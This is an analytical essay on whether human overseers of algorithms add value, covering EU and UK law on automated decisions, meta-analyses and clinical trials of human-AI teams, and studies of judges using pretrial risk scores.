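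A person who oversees a machine needs enough time, independent information, the skill to judge the case, the authority to change the result and the freedom to use that authority. An institution can check whether its overseers have each of these.

| Condition | What the person needs | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Long enough to read the file and think | Compare minutes per case with the time a careful reading takes |
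| Information | Evidence that does not come from the machine | Log whether the person opens the original records |
| Skill | The ability to decide the case unaided | Give test cases with the recommendation hidden |
| Authority | The power to change the result before it takes effect | Count how many overrides managers later reverse |
| Freedom to disagree | No penalty for an override | Compare the paperwork and appraisals of those who override with those of people who do not |

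Time is the easiest limit on oversight to measure. Suppose a caseworker has 420 minutes a day to review 140 cases, or three minutes for each. If a file takes 20 minutes to read properly, she can read only 21 a day, or 15% of her cases, however well trained or willing she is.

Agencies can easily discourage staff from disagreeing with an AI system without meaning to. Some require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override. Green thinks such rules should be tested, and they may well discourage careless overrides. But if accepting the system's recommendation requires neither, a busy caseworker has a reason to accept it.

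How often reviewers override a machine does not by itself show whether their oversight is real. European and British regulators have warned that a process may count as fully automated if people hardly ever disagree with the machine. An override rate close to zero is a reason to look more closely, but it does not prove rubber-stamping, because a conscientious reviewer would also seldom disagree with an excellent machine. Nor does a high rate prove that oversight is good. The table shows a hypothetical example in which a machine recommends one of two options in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100 of them.

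| Reviewer | Machine errors corrected | Correct recommendations overturned | Override rate | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 |
| Overrides selectively | 60 | 18 | 7.8% | 58 |
| Overrides freely | 60 | 90 | 15% | 130 |

The reviewer who overrides most often leaves more wrong decisions than the one who approves everything. In general, let e be the machine's error rate, d the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and f the share of its correct recommendations that she overturns. Her review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if

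e × d > (1 − e) × f.

If a machine is wrong in 10% of cases and a human reviewer corrects half of its errors, her review reduces the total number of errors as long as she overturns fewer than about 5.6% of its correct recommendations. If the machine is wrong in only 2% of cases and she still corrects half of its errors, the limit falls to about 1%. This illustrates Bainbridge's problem, which is that a better machine needs a more discriminating overseer.

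To estimate d and f, an institution needs cases in which it knows the right answer. Airport security services get them by inserting images of weapons into luggage scans. A benefits office could mix files with known errors into its caseworkers' queues.

An institution can test how much a machine influences officials' value judgements, even though no one can plant a known error in such a judgement. It could give officials the same hypothetical file and randomly vary the machine's recommendation. Suppose 90 out of 100 officials stop a payment when the machine recommends stopping it, but only 15 out of 100 do when it recommends continuing. Because the facts are identical, the recommendation has changed the result for about 75 in every 100. That figure is a fair measure of the machine's actual authority, even if the officials are formally responsible for the decision.

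### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. In contract and consent cases, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

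The word "solely" creates the loophole that Green describes. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU closed part of it by ruling that a credit score is itself a decision when the lender draws strongly on it. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation must comply even if nobody invokes the right, according to *Who is making the (automated) decisions* by the law firm Bristows.

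A person subject to a decision under Article 22 is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the applicant can now demand from the credit agency (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The CJEU left the German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception for credit scoring, National Law Review reported.

The judgment matters to the sceptics' case because, as Verfassungsblog observes, the classification rests on a finding of fact about how lenders behave. That gives figures such as override rates legal weight. Oddly, it also means that the same score could be a decision or mere information depending on which bank buys it, and the agency may not know which it is.

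It also leaves a large gap. Suppose officials follow a machine's recommendation in 70% of cases and would have decided half of those differently without it. The machine changes the result in 35% of cases, but a court might well find that the officials do not draw on it strongly enough for Article 22 to apply.

### The revision of Article 22 and the British alternative

Article 22 is still in force unchanged, but it is under revision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would have reworded Article 22 to specify when automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new wording abandoned a prohibition with limited exceptions and could reduce human intervention to a formality.

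The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seemed at first to agree. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi welcomed an early Council draft that left out the change to Article 22. But a later draft from May 2026, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), seems to bring part of it back. It again describes Article 22 as a right, but adds that a company may automate a decision under the contract exception even if a human could have made it. At present, a bank that relies on this exception risks the objection that a loan officer could have made the decision. The draft would remove that objection, though the applicant could still ask for a person to intervene afterwards.

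The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own in February, and that the final talks can begin only after that. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Daten-Omnibus* that any line of the text can still change until the talks end.

Britain has already gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the general restriction on automating significant decisions, inherited from the EU, with a general permission but kept tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that automates such a decision must tell the person affected, let them respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result.

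The British approach gives companies less reason to appoint a nominal reviewer. An EU company that cannot use any of the exceptions has to put a person into the process, and a nominal reviewer is the cheapest way to do so. A British company can usually admit that a machine decides. It still has some reason to claim that a person is meaningfully involved, because the safeguards cost money and would then not apply. Much therefore depends on how strictly the regulator interprets "meaningfully involved". Its draft guidance is more specific than anything Green found, but it describes what the reviewer must do and does not require evidence that her involvement improves the decisions. The British approach also removes the general protection against automated decisions, so people have to rely on remedies after the event.

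### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with oversight more directly. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many that assess creditworthiness, determine eligibility for public benefits or help judges apply the law. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

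Article 14 also names automation bias, the possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. The law therefore recognises that a person can have every formal power and still just follow the machine. Its remedy is weak, however, because the system must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency, but Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the machine's output.

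The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for the police and border authorities. Two people may still make the same mistake if both look at the machine's answer first.

None of this is binding yet, because an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start applying in August 2026. Digital Policy Alert lists the amendment as in force since 27 July. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Agencies could use the delay to find out whether their overseers can do what Article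 14 calls for.

### Testing the oversight before relying on it

Green would make such tests compulsory. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to publish a written case for it. The agency would first have to show that the use is acceptable, since no reviewer can correct a system whose purpose is unjust. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, Green would let the algorithm decide mostly or entirely on its own. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

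The experiments would begin with laypeople, who can be recruited quickly and cheaply, then move to the officials who would use the system. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for instance by checking whether officials override the algorithm more often for one racial group than for another. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan first. Green bases this requirement on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

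This procedure would probably have stopped Robodebt. Officials would have had to publicly defend income averaging, which their own lawyers had warned them about. In Utah, the medical licensing board could have raised its concerns before the prescription trial began.

The proposal is less convincing where it makes human judgement the default. Nobody requires judges to prove that they estimate risk well, and the New York bail study suggests that many do not. If an agency must keep its existing process until it has tested every alternative, that process will continue to treat some people badly in the meantime. A fairer rule would require the same evidence for the existing process as for the alternatives, and would compare officials alone, officials with the algorithm, and the algorithm alone.

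Followers of Meehl can reply more boldly that if the machine decides better, a reviewer who approves everything is making the best choice available to her, and the institution should stop paying for the review. This answers the worry about accuracy. But it concedes the sceptics' main point, that the institution has replaced human judgement and ought to say so, because citizens can accept or reject replacement only if they know about it.

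### A route of appeal

Another defence is that even weak oversight gives claimants somebody to write to, if an official has the formal power to change a result. It took a person to uncover the error in Catherine Taylor's background check. An agency that keeps some officials on its cases also keeps people who know the work and could take it over again if the machine failed.

Green doubts that a right to human intervention after a decision achieves much. Like Huq, he expects that many people would lack the knowledge or means to use it, and he adds that the remedy may come too slowly to prevent harm. The reviewer may also be no better than anyone else at judging the machine's output.

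Even if appeals are worth having, they do not require a nominal reviewer at the start. Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions a year and staff spend three minutes reviewing each, or 500 hours in all. If 3% of the people affected appeal, trained staff could spend 100 minutes on each of the 300 appeals in the same 500 hours. The office could set aside some of that time to review a random sample of the other cases, which would catch some of the errors that nobody appeals.

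A nominal reviewer can even make an appeal harder. A claimant who is told by letter that an officer has considered her case has no reason to suspect a software error. If the decision legally counts as the officer's, she also loses the right to human intervention that Article 22 would have given her against a fully automated decision.

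## Whether people with AI decide better than either alone

Human reviewers who change a machine's decisions can make them worse as well as better, though sceptics mostly worry that reviewers change too little. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on whether a person and an AI together decide better than either would alone, nearly all using tasks where the results can be scored.

### Two standards of comparison

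Suppose an AI classifies 900 of 1,000 scans correctly, while a doctor working alone gets 750 right. When the doctor sees the AI's answers before deciding, she corrects 40 of its 100 errors but wrongly overrides 90 of its correct answers. Together they get 850 right (900 + 40 − 90), which is 100 more than the doctor alone but 50 fewer than the AI alone.

A trial that compares doctors who use an AI with doctors who do not can show that the AI helps, but not whether the AI would do better without the doctor. To find that out, researchers have to test for synergy, which means that the person and the AI together do better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

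A person who reviews an AI's answers, such as a doctor, improves on them only if the wrong answers she corrects outnumber the right answers she overturns. If the AI is more accurate than she is, meeting this condition is enough for the pair to outperform both. If she is more accurate, the pair must also outperform her, so the AI's advice must correct more of her errors than it introduces. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a formal version of these conditions, assuming that the person never rejects an answer that she and the AI both reached independently.

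A person and an AI can't gain much from working together if they fail on the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore argues that a hospital should check how much a language model's errors overlap with its clinicians' errors before relying on the model as a second reader.

### The average result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis that Li and colleagues cite against combining people and machines, used both standards. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments came from 74 papers and yielded 370 comparisons, known as effect sizes.

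The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g. To calculate g, they took the difference between two average scores, divided it by the standard deviation of individual scores, and corrected for small samples. If one group averages 75 points, another averages 70 and the standard deviation is 10, g is about 0.5.

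People with AI did better than people alone, with an average effect size (g) of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average result with AI would beat about 74% of the results people achieved without it. But people with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (average g of −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On the same bell-curve assumption, the average combined result would beat only about 41% of the results from the better of the two alone.

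This loss may look slightly larger than it is. Vaccaro and her co-authors used each experiment's results to identify the better partner, so chance will sometimes have raised that partner's score. A hospital may also not know in advance whether its doctors or its software will do better, and combining them could protect it from choosing the wrong one. Publication bias is a less likely explanation, because journals presumably prefer to publish experiments in which the combination worked.

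A bigger problem is that these AI systems are old. Most were not generative AI, which produces text or images, so the results might not apply to language models. The same researchers have since addressed this in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) with a meta-analysis that updates itself. AI agents find new experiments with generative AI, extract the results and recalculate the averages.

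By 26 October 2026, the researchers had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second comparison uses only 54 experiments, because most of the roughly 450 collected never tested the AI alone. When the researchers removed eight experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank to g = −0.20.

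The agents may have missed or misread some studies, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves. They also included only peer-reviewed work, which usually tests models that are no longer the best available. Still, the two collections show the same pattern even though they hardly overlap. So far, more capable AI has not made synergy the norm. It may even make synergy harder to achieve, because a person has fewer errors to correct and more chances to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

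### When the person is the stronger partner

The experiments behind these averages had very different results. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

In one set of experiments, people with AI help did better than either alone on one task but worse than the AI alone on another, even though the design and the AI's accuracy were the same. The AI classified 73% of bird photographs correctly, people classified 81% correctly, and people who saw the AI's answers reached 90%. The AI was also 73% accurate at detecting fake hotel reviews, but people were only 55% accurate alone and 69% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell fake reviews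 from real ones have little basis for deciding when the AI is wrong.

Campagner and colleagues found the same pattern in seven medical studies. The doctors answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final answer. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published counts, compare the final answers with those of the doctors alone or the AI alone, whichever were more accurate.

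| What the doctors assessed | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Stronger partner's errors corrected | Stronger partner's correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 | 249 |
| Heart rhythms | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 | 102 |
| Risk of gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 | 702 |
| Small bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 | 360 |
| Spinal fractures | 79% | 78% | 88% | 48 | 21 |
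| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 226 | 156 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,072 | 713 |

Doctors and AI together did better than either alone in the three studies where doctors were at least slightly better than the AI, but not in the other four. Seven studies are too few to establish a rule, and five of them, including those four, used simulated AI advice.

In Campagner and colleagues' counts for the four failures taken together, doctors lost more by ignoring good advice from the AI than by accepting bad advice. Doctors who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 86% of the time, but those who were wrong when the AI was right also kept theirs 66% of the time. These counts suggest nearly the opposite of the "dominance trap" to which the researchers attribute the failures, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

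The kind of task seems to matter too. In the 2024 meta-analysis, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone on decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). On creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19), but it was based on only 34 effect sizes and the true effect could be zero. Choosing whether to detain or release a defendant is a decision task, so the negative figure is more relevant to courts.

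The researchers suspect that decision tasks go badly because the person and the AI usually each make the whole decision, and then the person has to choose between the two answers. It might be better to give each the part of the work it does best. In 2024 they found only three experiments that had tried this, with inconclusive results. In the 2026 data, dividing the work was associated with better results by both standards, as one might hope from the Swedish screening trial, MASAI. But the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

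### Doctors with language models

The most careful trials of people working with language models come from medicine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six descriptions of real patients. All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, a leading model at the time. Graders who did not know which doctors had GPT-4 scored each doctor's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

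The doctors' median score was 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The researchers offered several explanations. The model's answers depend heavily on how a user words the question, and the researchers had refined their wording while the doctors had to improvise theirs. Doctors may also have stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

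Results were better when the question was how to treat a patient. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) studied 92 doctors in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it but took about two minutes longer on each case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the doctors with GPT-4 did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

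Some of the same researchers then tried to design a better partnership. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a doctor. The doctor and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then listed the points of agreement and disagreement, and commented on each diagnosis. The 70 doctors worked on the same six cases as in the first trial. One group saw the AI's assessment before giving their own, and the other saw it afterwards.

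Doctors averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% without it. This is a clear improvement on the earlier trial, and the new design probably explains some of it, because the model's own score was about the same in both trials. But the doctors in the later trial were also more used to such tools. Only 8% of them had never used generative AI, whereas about a third of those in the earlier trial had little or no experience of it.

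The AI alone averaged 87%, so the doctors had reached its level but not exceeded it. The trial had only 30 answers from the AI alone, too few to detect a small difference, so it does not show whether doctors raise or lower the AI's accuracy.

The AI helped most with the cases that doctors would otherwise have handled worst, so there were fewer very low scores, an important benefit that the average doesn't show. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) similarly found the largest gains for extremely rare diseases, which doctors diagnosed least well on their own. But among doctors who answered before seeing the AI's assessment, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases and rose in 52.

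The trial also found that the doctor's answers can influence the AI's. The AI's list of possible diagnoses contained all three of the doctor's in 3% of sampled cases when the AI answered first, and in 48% when it had already seen the doctor's answers, even though its instructions were to ignore them. An AI that copies the doctor's answers cannot correct them, so a hospital that wants an independent check should keep those answers from the AI until it has given its own.

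A more recent study resembles the example of the 1,000 scans. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer a total of 736 questions, first alone and then with an AI that cited medical sources. The doctors got 521 right alone and 608 right with the AI. The published counts imply that the AI alone got 644 right. The doctors corrected 31 of its 92 errors but did not follow 67 of its correct answers, so they got 36 fewer right with the AI than it got alone.

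In that study, 37 of the 46 doctors scored higher with the system than without it, eight scored the same and one scored lower. A hospital that intends to keep its doctors in charge would have good reason to buy such a system, even though its doctors would make more mistakes using it than it would make alone.

### How radiologists weigh an AI's prediction

These trials show that people often fail to make full use of good advice, but not how they go wrong. To find out, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to estimate the chance of various problems from chest X-rays. The radiologists saw the X-rays alone, with an AI's estimates, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Because few of these problems have a definitive test, the researchers counted an answer as accurate if it agreed with the combined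 opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their results on average. Their results did improve when they saw the clinical history, which contained information the AI lacked, such as whether the patient had a cough, which can help to distinguish an infection from a cancer. Supporters of combining people and machines have this kind of human advantage in mind. It may not last, since the main obstacle to giving the AI such records was collecting them while protecting patients' privacy.

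The radiologists did not simply ignore the AI. Their estimates moved towards its estimates, which helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. The researchers explain this by comparing the radiologists with an ideal reasoner. They express a belief as odds, so that a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1, and use the equation

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds).

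An ideal reasoner gives full weight to both sources, so b and d equal 1. The radiologists had a lower b than d, which means they gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion. Suppose a radiologist starts with odds of 2 to 1 and the AI's evidence should triple them to 6 to 1. If b is 0.5 and d is 1, she only reaches about 3.5 to 1.

The radiologists also tended to mistakenly treat the AI's estimate as independent of their own, and so counted some evidence twice. Both estimates were based on the same X-ray, so they partly relied on the same evidence. If a shadow has already led a radiologist to odds of 2 to 1, and the AI's estimate depends on the same shadow, the correct odds may still be close to 2 to 1.

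People who give the AI too little weight benefit less from its advice, but that alone would never leave them worse off than with no advice. Counting the same evidence twice can leave them worse off, which explains why adding accurate information did not improve the results.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's estimate, and only a few to a radiologist who does. If radiologists could learn to combine the evidence correctly, many more cases would be best handled by the two together. So even when the AI is good, the usual practice of showing everyone its answer needs evidence that doing so helps.

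### Groups whose errors cancel

If people are bad at combining their own opinion with an AI's, a formula could do it for them. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. They had 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from doctors and asked five language models for their own. They then simulated groups of different sizes and combined each group's lists with a weighted vote.

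In this vote, a diagnosis earns one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The formula weights the points from a model's list according to how accurate that model was on other cases, and the points from a doctor's list according to how accurate doctors in general were on other cases.

Suppose a patient has lupus. One doctor lists rheumatoid arthritis first and lupus second, another lists Lyme disease first and lupus second, and a model lists a viral infection first and lupus second. If the three lists have equal weight, and a diagnosis gets one point for first place and half a point for second, lupus gets 1.5 points and each of the others gets one. The combined list ranks lupus first, although neither the doctors nor the model did.

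Mixed groups of doctors and models did better than groups of only doctors or only models. Adding a single doctor improved every model's results, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average doctor. The five models together outperformed 85% of the doctors, and adding doctors improved their combined results too.

This is because doctors and models make different mistakes. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual doctor had included it. When a doctor and a model were both wrong, they seldom gave the same wrong answer. Two models did so more often. There are tens of thousands of possible disorders, so answers are more likely to agree when they are right than when they are wrong.

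This is the strongest evidence of synergy in the studies described here, but no doctor in the study saw an AI's advice or decided whether to follow it, because the formula chose the final answer. A hospital that treated patients on that basis would be replacing human judgement, even though it used human opinions, because no person would decide the individual case. Zöller and colleagues suggest giving the group's answer to the responsible doctor as a recommendation. The doctor would then have to weigh it against her own opinion, which is where the radiologists went wrong.

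The gain in practice may also be smaller. The platform's editors chose cases partly for their educational value, which may have left out many easy ones, and the researchers regard the improvement they found as an upper limit. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and a newer model that rarely missed a diagnosis would leave doctors less to contribute.

### When people disagree about what is better

Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* quotes Vito Trianni, one of the study's authors, as saying the approach could transfer to the legal system. It would work less well for bail decisions. A judge can only detain or release, so a person and a machine that are both wrong must give the same wrong answer. Lenient and strict judges also disagree partly because they have different values. A vote between them would produce a compromise that might be fair,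 but it would not bring them closer to a correct answer as it does in diagnosis.

The experiments mostly avoid this problem by using tasks with a known answer, and otherwise rely on experts to judge the answers. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, only the final diagnosis had a right answer fixed in advance, and graders used their judgement to mark the rest. This is a reasonable way to assess whether a symptom supports a diagnosis, but less so whether a patient should accept a long recovery for a better chance of a cure, because a high score would then only mean that the doctor shared the graders' priorities.

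Even where every case has a right answer, values can determine whether there is synergy. Suppose that in the scan example, the AI's 100 errors are 60 missed cancers and 40 false alarms. The doctor finds 40 of the missed cancers, and all 90 of her mistaken overrides are new false alarms.

| | Missed cancers | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Doctor with AI | 20 | 130 | 150 |

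The AI alone makes fewer errors in total, but the doctor with the AI misses 40 fewer cancers and raises 90 more false alarms. The doctor with the AI therefore does less harm if a missed cancer is more than 2.25 times as bad as a false alarm. Two people who accept every number in the table could still disagree about whether to keep the doctor involved, because they could weigh the two kinds of error differently. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about radiology and bail decisions, where it may be worth keeping a person who prevents rare but terrible errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average.

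The hospital could also lower the AI's threshold for reporting a cancer, which might find the same 40 cancers with fewer than 90 extra false alarms. A fair test of synergy would first set the AI to weigh missed cancers against false alarms as the doctor does, but trials that report only overall accuracy compare the two without this step.

Values also determine which comparison matters. Someone who follows Meehl will compare a person working with AI to whichever of the two does better alone, and will usually conclude that a court or clinic should use one of them alone. Someone who thinks that a person must pass sentence, however good the machine, will instead compare a judge who has AI advice to one who doesn't. The experiments suggest that the advice usually helps, at least with the factual part of the decision.

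A court could test the rest of the decision too, by separating the judge's estimate of risk from her values. Agarwal and colleagues did something similar when they asked radiologists both how likely a problem was and whether to follow it up. Suppose a judge says in advance that a needless detention is three times as bad as a release followed by a crime. This implies that she should detain only defendants with more than a 75% chance of committing a crime if released. If she detains many whose risk she puts at 60%, she is not acting on the values she stated, or she has other reasons she left out. The court could then see whether such cases become rarer when she has AI advice, without deciding whether three is the right number.

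## What judges do when given risk scores

Most studies of the risk scores that American courts use test how well they predict, and few look at how judges use them. The best evidence on that comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers chose at random the cases in which a judge would see a score. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

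### The Public Safety Assessment

The judge in Dane County received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the best-known pretrial tools in the United States. It uses nine factors covering the defendant's age and criminal history, and leaves out race and gender. It produces two scores on six-level scales, one for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date and one for the risk of a new crime, along with a yes-or-no warning of violent crime.

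A second formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge can impose cash bail, where the defendant must deposit money with the court to go free, or release the defendant without a deposit, which the county calls a signature bond. The second formula considers factors such as the county's resources and how much misbehaviour the county will tolerate. The recommendation therefore combines the three scores, which are predictions, with a value judgement that somebody made before the judge saw the case.

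Cash bail is not the same as detention. Some defendants pay and go home, while others cannot pay and stay in jail.

### The trial in Dane County

The researchers analysed 1,891 first arrests. One judge held all the hearings over 30 months, according to a Harvard Gazette article that The Good Men Project republished. The judge saw the PSA and its recommendation in about half of the cases and decided the rest without them.

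To find out whether the PSA made the judge's decisions more accurate, the researchers needed to know how each defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. As in the New York study, they could observe this only for some defendants, in this case those who got one. A defendant who paid cash bail and stayed out of trouble might have done so to avoid losing the money.

Random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, of whom 700 would commit no crime on a signature bond. Because defendants were assigned at random, this number should be about the same in both groups. If the judge gives signature bonds to 560 of these 700 without the PSA and to 580 with it, needless cash bails fall from 140 to 120. The researchers don't know the true number, but the drop would still be 20 if it were 650 or 750.

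The table compares the judge's decisions with the recommendations, including those the judge never saw. The counts come from an earlier draft, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024).

| | PSA hidden (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge and PSA disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Judge imposed bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
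| Judge imposed bail when the PSA advised against it | 15% | 11% |

When the judge did not see the recommendation, the decision differed from it in about 30% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. The overall rate of cash bail hardly changed, because the judge imposed it on more of the people the PSA rated as risky and on fewer of the others.

This reshuffling did not make the decisions measurably more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in needless cash bails, in releases followed by a new crime, or in the two errors combined. They also found none for men, women, white defendants or non-white defendants separately. The judge's departures from the recommendation did not reliably correct its mistakes either.

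These are interim results from about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method. They come from one county and, more seriously, from one judge. Another judge might have trusted the PSA more, or had more to learn from it. The researchers evaluate every decision by what the defendant would have done if released on a signature bond. They do not test whether cash bail would have prevented the crime, so they can count a bail decision as correct even if the bail achieved nothing.

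### The PSA without the judge

No court in the trial let the PSA decide alone, but the researchers could still calculate limits on how well it would have done. In 943 cases, the judge did not see the PSA. In 195 of these, the PSA recommended cash bail but the judge gave a signature bond, so the defendants' behaviour after release is on record. If, for example, 150 of these defendants committed no new crime, following the PSA would have required cash bail needlessly in 150 more cases.

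In another 89 cases the judge imposed bail against the PSA's recommendation, and nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved without bail. Even if all 89 bails were needless, following the PSA would still have produced at least 61 more needless bails than the judge imposed.

Using a more refined version of this reasoning, the researchers found that the PSA alone would have led to substantially more needless cash bails than the judge's decisions, with no significant overall difference between the two in the number of signature bonds followed by a new crime. They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model that newer models have since overtaken, and asked it to choose between bail and release. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge for every group of defendants they examined. However, the judge had the advantage of access to facts about the case that the model never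 received.

Whether the judge did better overall than the PSA depends on L, the quantity from the detention example, which here measures how bad needless cash bail is compared with a release followed by a crime. The researchers tried values of L from 0.01 to 100. At 1.78 and above, the data indicated that the judge did better. Below 1.78, the data did not indicate that either did better.

An L of 1.78 corresponds to a threshold of 1.78/2.78, or 64%. Someone who accepts this value would impose cash bail only on a defendant with at least a 64% chance of committing a new crime if released on a signature bond. The figure marks where the evidence becomes strong enough to conclude that the judge is better than the PSA, not where the judge becomes better, so a larger trial could move it. For white defendants and for women, the evidence was not strong enough to conclude this at any value of L.

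A single value of L also fits cash bail badly. Needless bail of a few hundred dollars may be a nuisance to a defendant with savings, but a poorer one could spend several weeks in jail and lose their job. Someone could therefore prefer the judge's decisions when defendants are poor and have no preference when they are rich.

The PSA can be harsher than the judge and still rank defendants well. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%, and recommending bail more often tends to produce more needless bails. The county could change the second formula so that it recommends bail less often. We can't tell from the trial whether the PSA would still do worse than the judge if it recommended bail as often as the judge imposed it. The PSA's recommendations may have differed from the judge's decisions partly because the judge and the people who set the formula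 disagreed about how much risk to tolerate.

### Judges who beat the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) separated skill from leniency by comparing each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. It studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city had developed a risk tool that recommended detention for about the riskiest 16% of defendants. Judges rejected 54% of the tool's recommendations to detain but only 12% of its recommendations to release. The Dane County judge did almost the same when shown the PSA, rejecting 48% of recommendations for bail and 11% of those against it.

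The researchers couldn't observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so, as in the New York study, they compared judges who saw similar people. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The researchers plotted misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested for a new offence) against release rates, then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate how the whole group would have behaved if everyone had been released.

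The researchers estimated that 90% of the judges had more misconduct among the people they released than the algorithm would have had at the same release rate. The average difference was 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, though this estimate is rough (the standard error is 14 points). The misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%, and the researchers estimated a rate of 14.7% for all defendants. If that is right, the people judges detained were on average less risky than those they released.

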